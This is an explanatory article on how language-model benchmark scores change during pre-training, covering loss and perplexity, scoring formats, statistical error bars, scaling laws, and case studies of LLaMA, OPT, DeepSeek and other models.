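# How Benchmark Scores Change During Language Model Pre-training, and How Far They Can Be Predicted

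## What a benchmark score measures in an unfinished model

Pre-training is the first and longest phase of training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, using a very large collection of web pages, books and code. This takes weeks or months, so developers save copies of the model along the way, test each copy on the same sets of questions (benchmarks), and plot the scores against the amount of training.

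Developers use these curves to check that a training run is on track. Researchers also use them to study whether abilities develop steadily or appear suddenly during training, and whether they are predictable. Both uses depend on what a single point on the curve means, which is less obvious than it seems when the model is only partly trained.

### Pre-training, loss and perplexity

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At every position, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights (or parameters), the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes four models that Meta trained this way, with 6.7 to 65.2 billion weights. Meta trained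 the smallest on 1 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, adjusting the weights once per batch, or about 250,000 times. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. A trajectory is the sequence of scores that one model gets on one benchmark across its checkpoints.

Training reduces the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a text, "really" 0.02 after "I", "like" 0.25 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.01 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these made-up probabilities are 2.996, 3.912, 1.386 and 4.605. They add up to 12.899, so their average, the loss,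 is 3.225.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 25. A model that spread its probability evenly over 25 tokens at every position would have the same perplexity. Some authors report "log-perplexity", which is the loss. If a later checkpoint gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 and leaves the rest unchanged, the loss falls to 2.878 and the perplexity to about 18.

Perplexity depends directly on how the tokenizer splits the text, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* points out, so figures from models with different tokenizers do not compare well. Loss also depends on which text it is averaged over. A model can memorise text that is repeated many times in training, so developers prefer to measure loss on text they kept out of training. For LLaMA, the loss on training text and on held-out text should differ little, since most of the training text was used only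 once.

### The benchmarks

A loss of 2.9 is better than 3.2, but a developer can't infer much from it about whether the model could pass a school exam. Developers use benchmarks to measure abilities like this. The benchmarks that recur in the cases below test reading comprehension, commonsense and trivia, and two other tests are harder.

The reading test, *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017), contains nearly 98,000 four-option questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. In one passage, Alice hands a letter back to the mailman, saying she cannot pay the postage. In fact, her fiancé had agreed to put signs on the envelope, and she had already read his news from them. One question is why she gave the letter back. Matching words between the question and the passage leads to the wrong option, that she had no money. The correct option is that she already knew what the letter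 said. Lai and colleagues found that 59% of a sample of 500 questions needed some reasoning from one or more sentences.

HellaSwag is one of four commonsense tests. It consists of short descriptions of a situation, each with four possible continuations. In one, a woman chases a dog around outside and tries to give it a bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used a language model to write many wrong endings. They trained a classifier to tell real endings from machine-written ones, replaced the endings it caught easily, and repeated this until its accuracy stopped falling. Human raters then removed the machine-written endings that sounded realistic. People answered 95.6% of the resulting questions correctly, while the best model at the time answered 47.3% correctly.

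PIQA tests physical know-how with two options per question. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for running such tests, gives the example "how do you stab something?", with the options of sticking a sharp object through it or pinning it with a sharp object.

SIQA questions are about social situations. In one example from *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), Jordan leans towards Tracy to tell her a secret, and the model has to choose the reason, which is to make sure that no one else could hear. Each question has three options, and the wrong ones are often sensible in themselves because Sap and colleagues collected them by asking people for the right answer to a related question.

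In each WinoGrande item, the model fills a blank with one of two options. For example, the blank in "John moved the couch from the garage to the backyard to create space ..." can be filled with "garage" or "backyard". According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), WinoGrande's creators removed items that simple classifiers could solve, which reduced the dataset from about 44,000 examples to 12,282.

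The trivia tests have no answer options. TriviaQA includes the question "The ancient city of Troy is located in what modern country?" (Turkey), and NaturalQuestions includes one about who wrote *On the Origin of Species*. Touvron and colleagues used the "closed-book" version, in which the model gets no document to look things up in.

MMLU and GSM8K are among the harder tests. MMLU has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law and medicine to abstract algebra. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the model has to write out its answers. The smallest LLaMA model solved 11.0% of GSM8K and the largest solved 50.9%.

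Several of these tests no longer separate the best finished models. For example, Gu and colleagues measured 97.5% on HellaSwag for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Developers still run them during pre-training because, early in training and in small models, multiple-choice questions give a much more useful signal than mathematics, coding or free writing.

### Scoring a model that only continues text

A model in the middle of pre-training has not been trained to follow instructions, so it may well respond to an exam question by writing another one. Evaluators get around this in three ways.

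One way to score a multiple-choice question is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options. The evaluator puts each option after the question and adds up the log probabilities of the option's tokens. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Gu and colleagues call this the cloze formulation. It penalizes long options, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Evaluators usually correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters in the option. For example, if a 40-character option has a total of −20 and an 80-character option has a total of −30, the short option has the higher total, but the long one scores higher per character, at −0.375 against −0.5.

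Whether evaluators compare raw totals or per-character scores can affect a result more than a good deal of training does. OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), scores 59.3% on HellaSwag with raw totals and 78.1% per character. For some tests, evaluators instead divide the option's probability by the probability it would have after the bare word "Answer:", which helps where the right answer contains unusual words. WinoGrande needs no such adjustment, because the evaluator fills the gap with each option and compares the probability of the rest of the sentence ("is small"), which is the same text both times.

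The second format is multiple choice. The prompt lists the options with letters, and the evaluator checks which letter the model gives the highest probability. Answering this way is a separate skill. Gu and colleagues followed a later version of the Ai2 model, OLMo-7B-0424, on MMLU and found that its letter score stayed at the level of guessing until about 400 billion tokens, while the cloze score was already informative. The finished model got 54.4% by letter and 42.4% by cloze. Much of the knowledge was probably there before 400 billion tokens, and what the model gained around that point was at least partly the ability to answer with a letter. A plot of the letter score alone would have made knowledge of MMLU's 57 subjects seem to appear suddenly. Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and keeping the better result, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Ai2's next generation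 of models, follows that rule. The rule is sensible for comparing finished models of different strength, but it can put a bend in a model's training curve where one format overtakes the other.

Trivia questions need the third format, exact match. The model writes an answer by taking the most probable token at each step. Touvron and colleagues cut this text off at the first line break, final dot or comma, put it in lower case, and removed articles and punctuation. The answer counts as correct only if the resulting text matches one on a list of accepted answers. For example, if the only accepted answer is "Turkey", then "The Turkey" is correct but "Somewhere in Turkey" is not.

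Whatever the format, the evaluator can put a few solved examples before the question, which makes the prompt few-shot. A prompt without examples is zero-shot. The examples don't change the model's weights and only show it what sort of text should come next, but that alone can raise a score. The smallest LLaMA scored 16.8% on NaturalQuestions with no examples and 26.1% with 64. The OLMES standard uses five examples, picked by hand to avoid problems such as four of the five answers being "A".

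Together, these choices can change a score substantially. Gu and colleagues found published scores ranging from 48.8% to 67.6% for the same finished model, Llama 2-13B, on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions. A trajectory is therefore meaningful only if the prompt, format and normalisation stay the same from the first checkpoint to the last.

The score also needs to be compared with chance level, which is what random guessing would get. Chance level is 25% on RACE, HellaSwag and MMLU, 33% on SIQA, 50% on PIQA and WinoGrande, and practically zero on tasks scored by exact match. A model that scores 50% on WinoGrande is therefore doing no better than guessing, while the largest LLaMA's 51.6% on the high-school part of RACE is about twice chance level.

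### From a probability to a mark

Loss changes smoothly because it is an average of log probabilities. Accuracy is computed from the same kind of probabilities, but in several steps, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) separate in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The first step is to take the log probability the model assigns to the correct option and exponentiate it, which gives that option's probability among everything the model might have written. The evaluator then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The option with the largest share becomes the model's answer, and the item scores 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

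In the question about Alice's letter, for example, option B is the lack of money and option D is correct. The following shares are invented and cover five successive checkpoints scored by option letter.

| Checkpoint | A | B | C | D (correct) | Log of D's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0 |
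| 4 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.42 | −0.87 | 0 |

The correct option's probability rises at every checkpoint, tripling between the first and the third, but the mark stays at 0. The mark changes to 1 at the fourth checkpoint, after a gain no larger than before. At the fifth, the correct option has its highest probability so far, but the mark returns to 0 because option B has gained what A and C lost and is now more probable. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same point with a correct option that has a probability of 0.4. The mark is 1 if the three wrong options split the remaining probability evenly, and 0 if one of them has all of it.

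They also measured how much each scoring step weakens the relationship between score and training compute, item by item, across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct option had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of items. That fell to about 40% of items when the calculation included the wrong options, and fell again after converting each option's share of the probability into a mark of 0 or 1. The Brier score, which uses the shares without rounding them, did not restore the correlation. Rounding therefore explains only part of the loss, and the larger part arises because a forecast of accuracy also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

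Items flip at different times, so averaging over thousands of them cancels some of this effect, and a benchmark average is far smoother than the last column of the table. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability among the wrong options do not cancel the way random errors do. Whether a shift matters depends on how close the rival was to the correct option on that item. If a training run makes the likeliest wrong answers even more likely throughout the benchmark, accuracy can stay flat while the probability of the right answers rises.

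### How precise a score is

Even a model that never changed would get a different score on a different set of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from all the questions that its makers could have written. If a model gets a fraction p of n independent questions right, the standard error of that fraction is

sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

and the range of 1.96 standard errors on either side is the 95% confidence interval. The table below applies this to the accuracies that Touvron and colleagues report for the smallest LLaMA, with the sizes of the validation sets. Researchers generally use those sets because the test answers are not public, as *WinoWhat* (2025) notes for WinoGrande.

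| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA | 1,954 | 48.9% | 1.13 points | 46.7% to 51.1% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 70.1% | 1.29 points | 67.6% to 72.6% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 76.1% | 0.43 points | 75.3% to 76.9% |

HellaSwag is about three times as precise as WinoGrande, almost entirely because it has eight times as many questions. The OLMES standard removes this advantage by sampling 1,000 questions from any set of more than 1,500, which raises the standard error on HellaSwag to 1.35 points. Gu and colleagues justify the smaller sample by arguing that differences in prompt format would outweigh the extra precision. This argument is reasonable for comparing scores from different laboratories, but it is weaker for tracking one model through training, where the format stays fixed and the interesting differences may be a point or less.

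Comparing two checkpoints requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. Two independent SIQA scores with standard errors of 1.13 points must differ by about 3.1 points to be significantly different at the usual 5% level. But checkpoints from one run answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so part of the error cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores, Miller's formula lowers the threshold to about 2.2 points. Neighbouring checkpoints are probably more strongly correlated, which would lower it further. These thresholds are consistent with the warning in *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

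The standard error on RACE needs a further correction because several questions are about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may miss all of them, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would. When Miller corrected for this, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points on the high-school part of RACE, but it tripled on DROP, another reading test.

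An easy way to get a steadier curve is to record the probability of the correct option instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Miller gives an example with two-option questions, where that probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The marks then have three times the variance of the probabilities. But a mean probability of 0.48 is harder to interpret than the share of questions a model gets right.

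These error bars don't include the variation between training runs. A run with a different seed (the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data) would end with somewhat different scores on the same questions.

### The scaling law for loss

Loss is far better behaved. Touvron and colleagues credit Kaplan and colleagues (2020) with working out how the loss of modern language models falls as a power of their size and data, and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) with refining the result. The common form of this scaling law is

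L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by fitting the formula to a set of training runs. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite data. If b is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the third term. Compute follows from the same two quantities: training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, which comes to about 4 × 10^22 for the smallest LLaMA.

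Within a single run, N is fixed and only D grows, so the loss should fall quickly at first and then flatten out towards E + A/N^a. A real run follows this curve only approximately, because the formula describes finished runs. Developers normally shrink the weight adjustments towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss further. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run usually predates this step, so its loss tends to be higher than the formula predicts.

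With such a formula, a developer can train a few small models, fit the five numbers, and estimate the loss of a model a hundred times more expensive before paying for it. But the people who pay for it mostly want to know what the model will be able to do, and benchmark scores may not rise predictably even if loss falls predictably. The steps from probability to mark are one reason for doubt, and scores measured during training give two more. The Chinese company Zhipu AI found that some scores stay at chance until the loss reaches a threshold, a pattern that researchers call emergence. The Japanese project LLM-jp recorded scores that rise and fall between neighbouring checkpoints.

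## LLaMA and OPT: scores that rise as training loss falls

Meta's LLaMA models, released in February 2023, are an early case in which benchmark scores mostly rose as training loss fell. During training, Touvron and colleagues repeatedly tested all four model sizes on two trivia benchmarks, TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions, and four commonsense benchmarks, HellaSwag, PIQA, SIQA and WinoGrande. Scores improved steadily and correlated with training perplexity on all except SIQA and WinoGrande.

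### LLaMA's steady curves and two exceptions

The table gives the scores at the end of training, measured with no solved examples in the prompt. It includes RACE, for which Touvron and colleagues published final scores but no training curve.

| Benchmark | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B | Gain from 7B to 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 50.0% | 56.6% | 65.1% | 68.2% | 18.2 points |
| NaturalQuestions | 16.8% | 20.1% | 24.9% | 23.8% | 7.0 points |
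| HellaSwag | 76.1% | 79.2% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 8.1 points |
| WinoGrande | 70.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 6.9 points |
| SIQA | 48.9% | 50.4% | 50.4% | 52.3% | 3.4 points |
| PIQA | 79.8% | 80.1% | 82.3% | 82.8% | 3.0 points |
| RACE, middle school | 61.1% | 61.6% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 6.8 points |
| RACE, high school | 46.9% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 4.7 points |

The models differ in training length as well as size, because Meta trained the two smaller ones on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. NaturalQuestions is the only row in which the largest model scores lower than a smaller one. With 64 solved examples in the prompt, the 65B model scores 39.9% and the smaller model 36.0%, so the dip probably has more to do with the wording of the 65B model's answers than with gaps in its knowledge.

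SIQA scores varied so much during training that Touvron and colleagues suspected the benchmark was unreliable. The test's small size explains part of this variation. The gain from the smallest model to the largest is 3.4 points, barely above the 3.1-point threshold for a significant difference between two independent scores, so improvement during training is hard to distinguish from noise. The wrong options are also plausible, which may add to the variation because a small shift in probability can then change the model's answer.

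WinoGrande was an exception for a different reason. The 33B and 65B models had similar scores throughout training, even though the 65B model had lower loss. Their final scores differ by one point, which is within the error for such a small test. On HellaSwag, which is more precise, the same two models differ by 1.4 points, and that gap is statistically significant. The gap on PIQA is only half a point, yet Touvron and colleagues did not count PIQA as an exception. The WinoGrande result is therefore weak evidence that commonsense reasoning had stopped improving as loss fell. Ai2 later measured this kind of noise on 30 benchmarks.

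LLaMA's curves also can't show how much of any difference is due to chance, because Meta trained each model size once. Meta didn't release the intermediate checkpoints either, so outsiders could not rescore them with a different prompt, or record the probability of the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

Researchers at Zhipu AI, who had found a loss threshold in their own models, therefore had to read LLaMA's losses and scores off the published plots. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), they plotted the six scores against training loss instead of tokens. Most points from all four sizes followed the same trend, with scores rising as loss fell. A 7B model late in its run and a 65B model early in its run scored about the same if their losses were equal.

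The 65B model fell below this trend while its loss was above 1.8. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that Meta smoothed the plotted curves. Smoothing makes a plotted value lag behind the true one when the true value changes quickly. The 65B model passed through those losses early, when its scores were probably rising fast, so its smoothed scores would look too low for the loss. Nobody outside Meta could check this without the checkpoints.

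### One curve for six sizes of OPT

For *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) obtained 147 checkpoints of OPT, an older family of Meta models, in six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion weights. LLaMA's readers had no such access. Meta trained every OPT size on the same 300 billion tokens with the same tokenizer, so their perplexities are directly comparable. Xia and colleagues measured perplexity on a held-out validation set of books, news, subtitles and other text. Using held-out text matters for OPT because only 180 billion of its training tokens were unique, so the models saw some text more than once.

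For benchmark scores, they used 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. In one task the model has to work out yesterday's date from today's, and in another it has to pick out the verb in a sentence of invented words. To save computing time, they left out tasks with 1,000 or more questions. They put two randomly chosen solved examples before each question and took the option with the highest length-normalised probability as the model's answer. They then averaged accuracy over all 74 tasks and plotted the average in four ways.

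The curves for the six model sizes largely overlapped when plotted against validation perplexity. Larger models did better at the same number of training tokens or steps, but smaller models did better at the same number of FLOPs, except for the 125M model.

The reversal follows from how each model's compute was split between size and data. By the 6 × N × D rule, the 13B model used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOPs on its 300 billion tokens. The 175B model had used the same amount after about 22 billion tokens, or 7% of its run. In terms of the scaling law, the larger model's penalty for finite size was already small at that point, but its penalty for finite data was still large. Loss depends on both size and data, and accuracy followed the loss. Xia and colleagues concluded that the larger OPT models had room to improve with more training, and Meta then trained LLaMA for longer.

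Small and large models could have the same average score but get different questions right. Xia and colleagues compared the models' predictions of single tokens, though not their answers to single questions. They followed about 102,000 tokens from a collection of old books through training and sorted them by whether the model's perplexity on each one was falling, rising or flat. Tokens that were flat for the 1.3B model after the first tenth of training, mostly function words and punctuation, were also flat for the larger models. Tokens that were flat for the 175B model at that stage were still improving in the smaller ones. When perplexity on these tokens was plotted against validation perplexity, models of different sizes again mostly followed the same curves. This suggests that the models learned much the same things in the same order, and that the larger ones got further. However, only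 about 60% of the tokens fit one of the three categories, and the rest showed no consistent trend.

Xia and colleagues also found that models of different sizes with equal validation perplexity can assign different probabilities to the same text. To produce such text, they subtracted the 30B model's next-token probabilities from the 125M model's and generated from the difference, which favours tokens that the small model makes more probable than the large one does. The results were grammatical but made little sense. In one passage, the narrator goes to bed, wakes her husband and finds that she is still asleep. The probability that the 125M model assigned to such text kept rising during training, while the 1.3B model's rose at first and then fell.

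### How the right answer pulls ahead

Across the 74 tasks, Xia and colleagues found that larger models gave lower perplexity, that is, higher probability, to both the correct and the incorrect options. They had expected, roughly, that models would improve at multiple choice by giving the incorrect options less and less probability.

The reason is probably that a wrong option is still grammatical, fits the topic and has the same form as the solved examples in the prompt, so a better language model predicts it better. Xia and colleagues also replaced every token in a set of film subtitles with a random one, and larger models still had lower perplexity on the text. They attribute this to larger models being better at using the pattern of the preceding text, even when that text is random.

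Accuracy therefore depends on which option gains probability faster. Suppose a question has two options, and an early checkpoint has a perplexity of 30 on the right one and 28 on the wrong one. A later checkpoint has perplexities of 15 and 14, and a third has 9 and 12. Both options become more probable at each step, but the model answers correctly only at the third checkpoint, because the right option's perplexity fell by 6 after the second checkpoint while the wrong option's fell by only 2.

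The OPT results add to Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that forecasting accuracy requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. For most of OPT's training, these probabilities rise together. The gap between them is small compared with the increases, and the loss mainly measures the increases. The gap still opened at a similar perplexity in models of different sizes, but this is an empirical finding about these models that the definition of loss does not guarantee.

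### Tasks with a breakthrough

BIG-Bench's creators had noticed that some tasks improve gradually from one model size to the next, while others stay low until a certain size and then jump. They called these patterns linearity and breakthroughness and defined a measure for each:

linearity = I / sqrt(mean of z²)

breakthroughness = I / sqrt(median of z²)

Here z is the change in score from one model size to the next, and I is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, made negative if the model with the highest score is smaller than the one with the lowest. If six models score 30, 34, 38, 42, 46 and 50, every z is 4 and I is 20, so both measures equal 5. If they score 30, 31, 32, 33, 34 and 50, I is still 20, but linearity falls to 2.8 and breakthroughness rises to 20, because the one large jump greatly increases the mean of the squares without affecting the median.

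Xia and colleagues computed both measures from the final OPT checkpoints. They found that the measures were not enough on their own, so they also inspected the plots by eye. They selected 12 linearity tasks, including date calculation and the grammar of invented words. They also selected 6 breakthroughness tasks, including matching English proverbs to Swahili ones, describing what a line of code does, and working out what someone means by an indirect answer.

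On the breakthrough tasks, average accuracy rose steeply once validation perplexity fell below about 8 (a loss of 2.08). In the 30B and 175B models, the perplexities of right and wrong options began to separate at the same point, which is good evidence for the divergence mechanism. The linear tasks fit this mechanism less well, because their accuracy rose gradually while the two average perplexities fell together and separated only at the end. However, the model can get more questions right before the averages separate, because the right option may become more likely relative to the wrong ones on some questions and less likely on others.

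The plots for single tasks also show that breakthroughs look sudden partly because only a few, widely spaced models are compared. A plot of finished models has one point per size, with nothing between 30B and 175B. The 175B model passed through the perplexities between those two points during training, and Xia and colleagues had 32 of its checkpoints. When scores are plotted over training, the tasks that seemed to jump between finished models improve gradually. Their scores still rise steeply below a perplexity of 8, but along a continuous curve.

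This conclusion is better supported for groups of tasks than for any single task. Single-task scores fluctuated widely from checkpoint to checkpoint, as scores on small tests do. On a task with 100 questions, one changed answer moves the score by one percentage point. Fluctuations that large could obscure a real jump or plateau on one task. Xia and colleagues say that the learning curve of a specific task remains difficult to predict, even though the average over 74 tasks follows perplexity closely.

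Xia and colleagues caution that the link between perplexity and accuracy might be weaker between models that were trained differently, since all the OPT models had the same training data and objective and similar training procedures. They cite Shin and colleagues (2022), who compared models trained on different data and found that lower perplexity did not go with better few-shot scores, although they used only four tasks and a few checkpoints. Xia and colleagues also tested only multiple choice, the format closest to next-token prediction, and left written answers to later work. LLaMA's trivia curves partly fill that gap because they come from written answers.

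### Trivia, commonsense and reading compared

LLaMA's final scores suggest that scale helps more on some kinds of test than on others, since they rose by 18 points on TriviaQA and 3 on PIQA. *The Fine Line* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores of six models at successive checkpoints, so the kinds of test can also be compared within a training run. The models have between 7 and 67 billion weights and come from several developers. One of them, OpenLLaMA-7B, is Yang and colleagues' own reproduction of an open model with the Llama 2 architecture. They trained it on 1 trillion tokens and tested it every 50 billion.

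The table shows four of its twenty checkpoints. BoolQ and SQuAD 2.0 are reading tests. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, while SQuAD 2.0 requires the model to answer with text from the passage or write that the question is impossible to answer.

| Benchmark | Kind | 50B tokens | 200B | 500B | 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 23.2% | 42.2% | 52.1% | 62.0% |
| NaturalQuestions | Trivia | 5.2% | 9.7% | 14.1% | 17.2% |
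| PIQA | Commonsense | 74.1% | 77.7% | 79.8% | 80.2% |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense | 57.0% | 67.4% | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| WinoGrande | Commonsense | 57.4% | 60.5% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| BoolQ | Reading | 61.7% | 65.4% | 70.9% | 74.5% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading | 52.7% | 65.9% | 65.5% | 63.5% |

Scores on commonsense benchmarks rise early in training. After a twentieth of the run, the PIQA score had covered 80% of the distance from chance to its final value, and the HellaSwag score 64%. A second 7B model, Amber, reached 66% on PIQA after 8 billion tokens, when it answered fewer than 1% of TriviaQA questions correctly. PIQA and WinoGrande scores then flattened, gaining less than a point in the second half of OpenLLaMA's run, while HellaSwag scores kept rising slowly. WinoGrande scores were slower to start rising than the other two, and Amber scored only 56% on it after 88 billion tokens.

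Trivia scores start rising late and keep rising. OpenLLaMA's TriviaQA score rose 10 points between 500 billion and 1 trillion tokens, more than its score on any other test in the table, and the much larger DeepSeek-67B's rose 9 points in the second half of its 2-trillion-token run. This is probably because trivia consists of separate facts, many of them rare in the training text, so later text still contains facts the model has not learned. The physical knowledge that PIQA tests, by contrast, appears in many texts in many forms.

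Reading comprehension scores don't follow a single pattern during training. BoolQ rose throughout OpenLLaMA's run, although a model that always gave the more common answer would do about as well as OpenLLaMA did early on. SQuAD 2.0 peaked at 200 billion tokens and then drifted, but in DeepSeek-67B it barely changed between 200 billion and 1 trillion tokens (40.4% and 42.3%) and then rose to 57.0%. LLaMA's RACE scores cover only finished models, so they don't show how scores change during training. Among those models, a tenfold increase in size raised the high-school RACE score by less than 5 points.

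Some of these irregularities arise because the model has to write an answer. Yi-34B, another of the six models, scored 54.9% on TriviaQA at 1.1 trillion tokens, 36.5% about 100 billion tokens later, and 49.1% after another 100 billion. NaturalQuestions scores fell and recovered at the same checkpoints, while HellaSwag scores rose by less than half a point each time. The model is unlikely to have lost a third of its trivia knowledge and regained most of it that quickly. More likely, the middle checkpoint phrased its answers in a way the scoring rule rejected.

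### An order of learning, or an order of formats

Yang and colleagues interpret their curves as a curriculum in which models learn basic abilities before more advanced ones. They say scores rise before about 300 billion tokens on tests of basic abilities (PIQA, HellaSwag, BoolQ, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA, a five-option commonsense test) and later on tests that require more advanced thinking (SIQA, MMLU, the ARC science questions and OpenBookQA, another science test). They also found that scores on MMLU and two Chinese exam collections, C-Eval and CMMLU, follow very similar curves within each model, and argue that progress on known tests can therefore predict progress on similar ones.

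Their tables are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that Baichuan2-7B may have learned to choose from a list of options, the skill that Gu and colleagues saw appear at about 400 billion tokens in OLMo-7B-0424. Between 220 and 660 billion tokens, Baichuan2-7B went from 25% to 47% on MMLU, from 26% to 47% on both CMMLU and C-Eval, from 27% to 61% on ARC's easier questions and from 35% to 45% on SIQA. All five scores rose from about chance level in the same period, although the tests cover two languages and subjects from law to social manners. That shared timing would be surprising if the model had been acquiring the knowledge for each test separately.

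The order of the supposed curriculum also changes from model to model. OpenLLaMA-7B scored 54% on the easier ARC questions at 50 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-7B was still at chance on them at 600 billion and finished at 68%. On CommonsenseQA, DeepSeek-7B scored 60% at its first checkpoint, while OpenLLaMA stayed near the chance level of 20% for 500 billion tokens. A difference in test format would explain both gaps, but Yang and colleagues report only one score per benchmark, so their data can't confirm it. The benchmarks in their late group are therefore weak evidence that reasoning about people or science develops after physical know-how. In the LLaMA runs, which scored SIQA by the probability of each full answer, the reported problem was high variance rather than a late start.

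The finding that does hold up across sizes is closer to the OPT result. Yang and colleagues observed that models of 7, 34 and 67 billion weights improve on commonsense and mathematics in a roughly synchronised way. The two DeepSeek models allow a stricter comparison. After 200 billion tokens, DeepSeek-67B was well ahead of DeepSeek-7B, with 71.3% against 63.7% on HellaSwag and 43.6% against 23.7% on TriviaQA. By then, it had used about 8 × 10^22 FLOPs, roughly what the 7B model used for its entire 2 trillion tokens. At that equal compute, the two are almost level:

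| Benchmark | DeepSeek-7B, 2,000B tokens | DeepSeek-67B, 200B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| HellaSwag | 73.4% | 71.3% |
| WinoGrande | 66.5% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| BoolQ | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| MMLU | 49.3% | 37.1% |

As with OPT, the larger model scores higher after the same number of training tokens, but not after the same amount of compute. The comparison somewhat favours the 7B model, because it had already gone through the extra drop in loss that comes at the end of a run. MMLU, one of the tests that seem to depend on learning the answer format, is the exception.

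### Word overlap with the training data

Model size and token count predict scores much less well across models from different developers. After about 1 trillion tokens, OpenLLaMA-7B roughly equalled Yi-34B on PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande and beat it on TriviaQA by 62% to 47%, while Yi-34B led on MMLU by 61% to 43%. The OPT study avoided this problem by training every model on the same data. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) instead varied the data and kept the training recipe fixed.

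They wanted to know how much of a benchmark score depends simply on whether the training text uses the same words as the benchmark. Their measure is the unigram cross-entropy:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is the share of the training text's words that are w. If "bath" makes up one word in 1,024 of the training text, each "bath" in the benchmark counts as 10 bits. If it makes up one in 4,096, each counts as 12 bits. The UCE is the average number of bits per word in the benchmark, so a lower value means a closer match. It doesn't depend on word order and can be computed before a model is trained.

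Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on samples of public web text. The table shows results on four of their ten benchmarks for the largest models, which have 3.36 billion weights and were each trained on 60 billion tokens. C4 is an older general web collection, DCLM is a newer filtered one, and FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational pages.

| Benchmark | C4 | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu |
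|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.04 bits, 49.0% | 11.06 bits, 48.5% | 11.21 bits, 46.6% |
| PIQA | 11.39 bits, 76.3% | 11.49 bits, 75.9% | 11.62 bits, 75.1% |
| SIQA | 11.32 bits, 42.3% | 11.16 bits, 42.7% | 11.62 bits, 42.0% |
| ARC, easier questions | 11.65 bits, 60.8% | 11.55 bits, 70.2% | 11.19 bits, 73.7% |

In every row, the data set with the lowest UCE gives the highest score, and the best data set differs from row to row. The educational pages help most with science questions and least with commonsense questions. Each gap on SIQA is far too small to be convincing on its own, but the order was the same at all three model sizes.

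Data sets differ in many ways besides vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also varied the match within a single data set. They ranked the documents in DCLM by how much each one improved the match with seven benchmarks, kept between 20% and 80% of them, and trained models of 1.34 billion weights on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose almost linearly, by about 14 points per bit of UCE. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. Leaked test questions explain little of the rise. When Kim and colleagues removed the documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, selected again and retrained, 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain remained.

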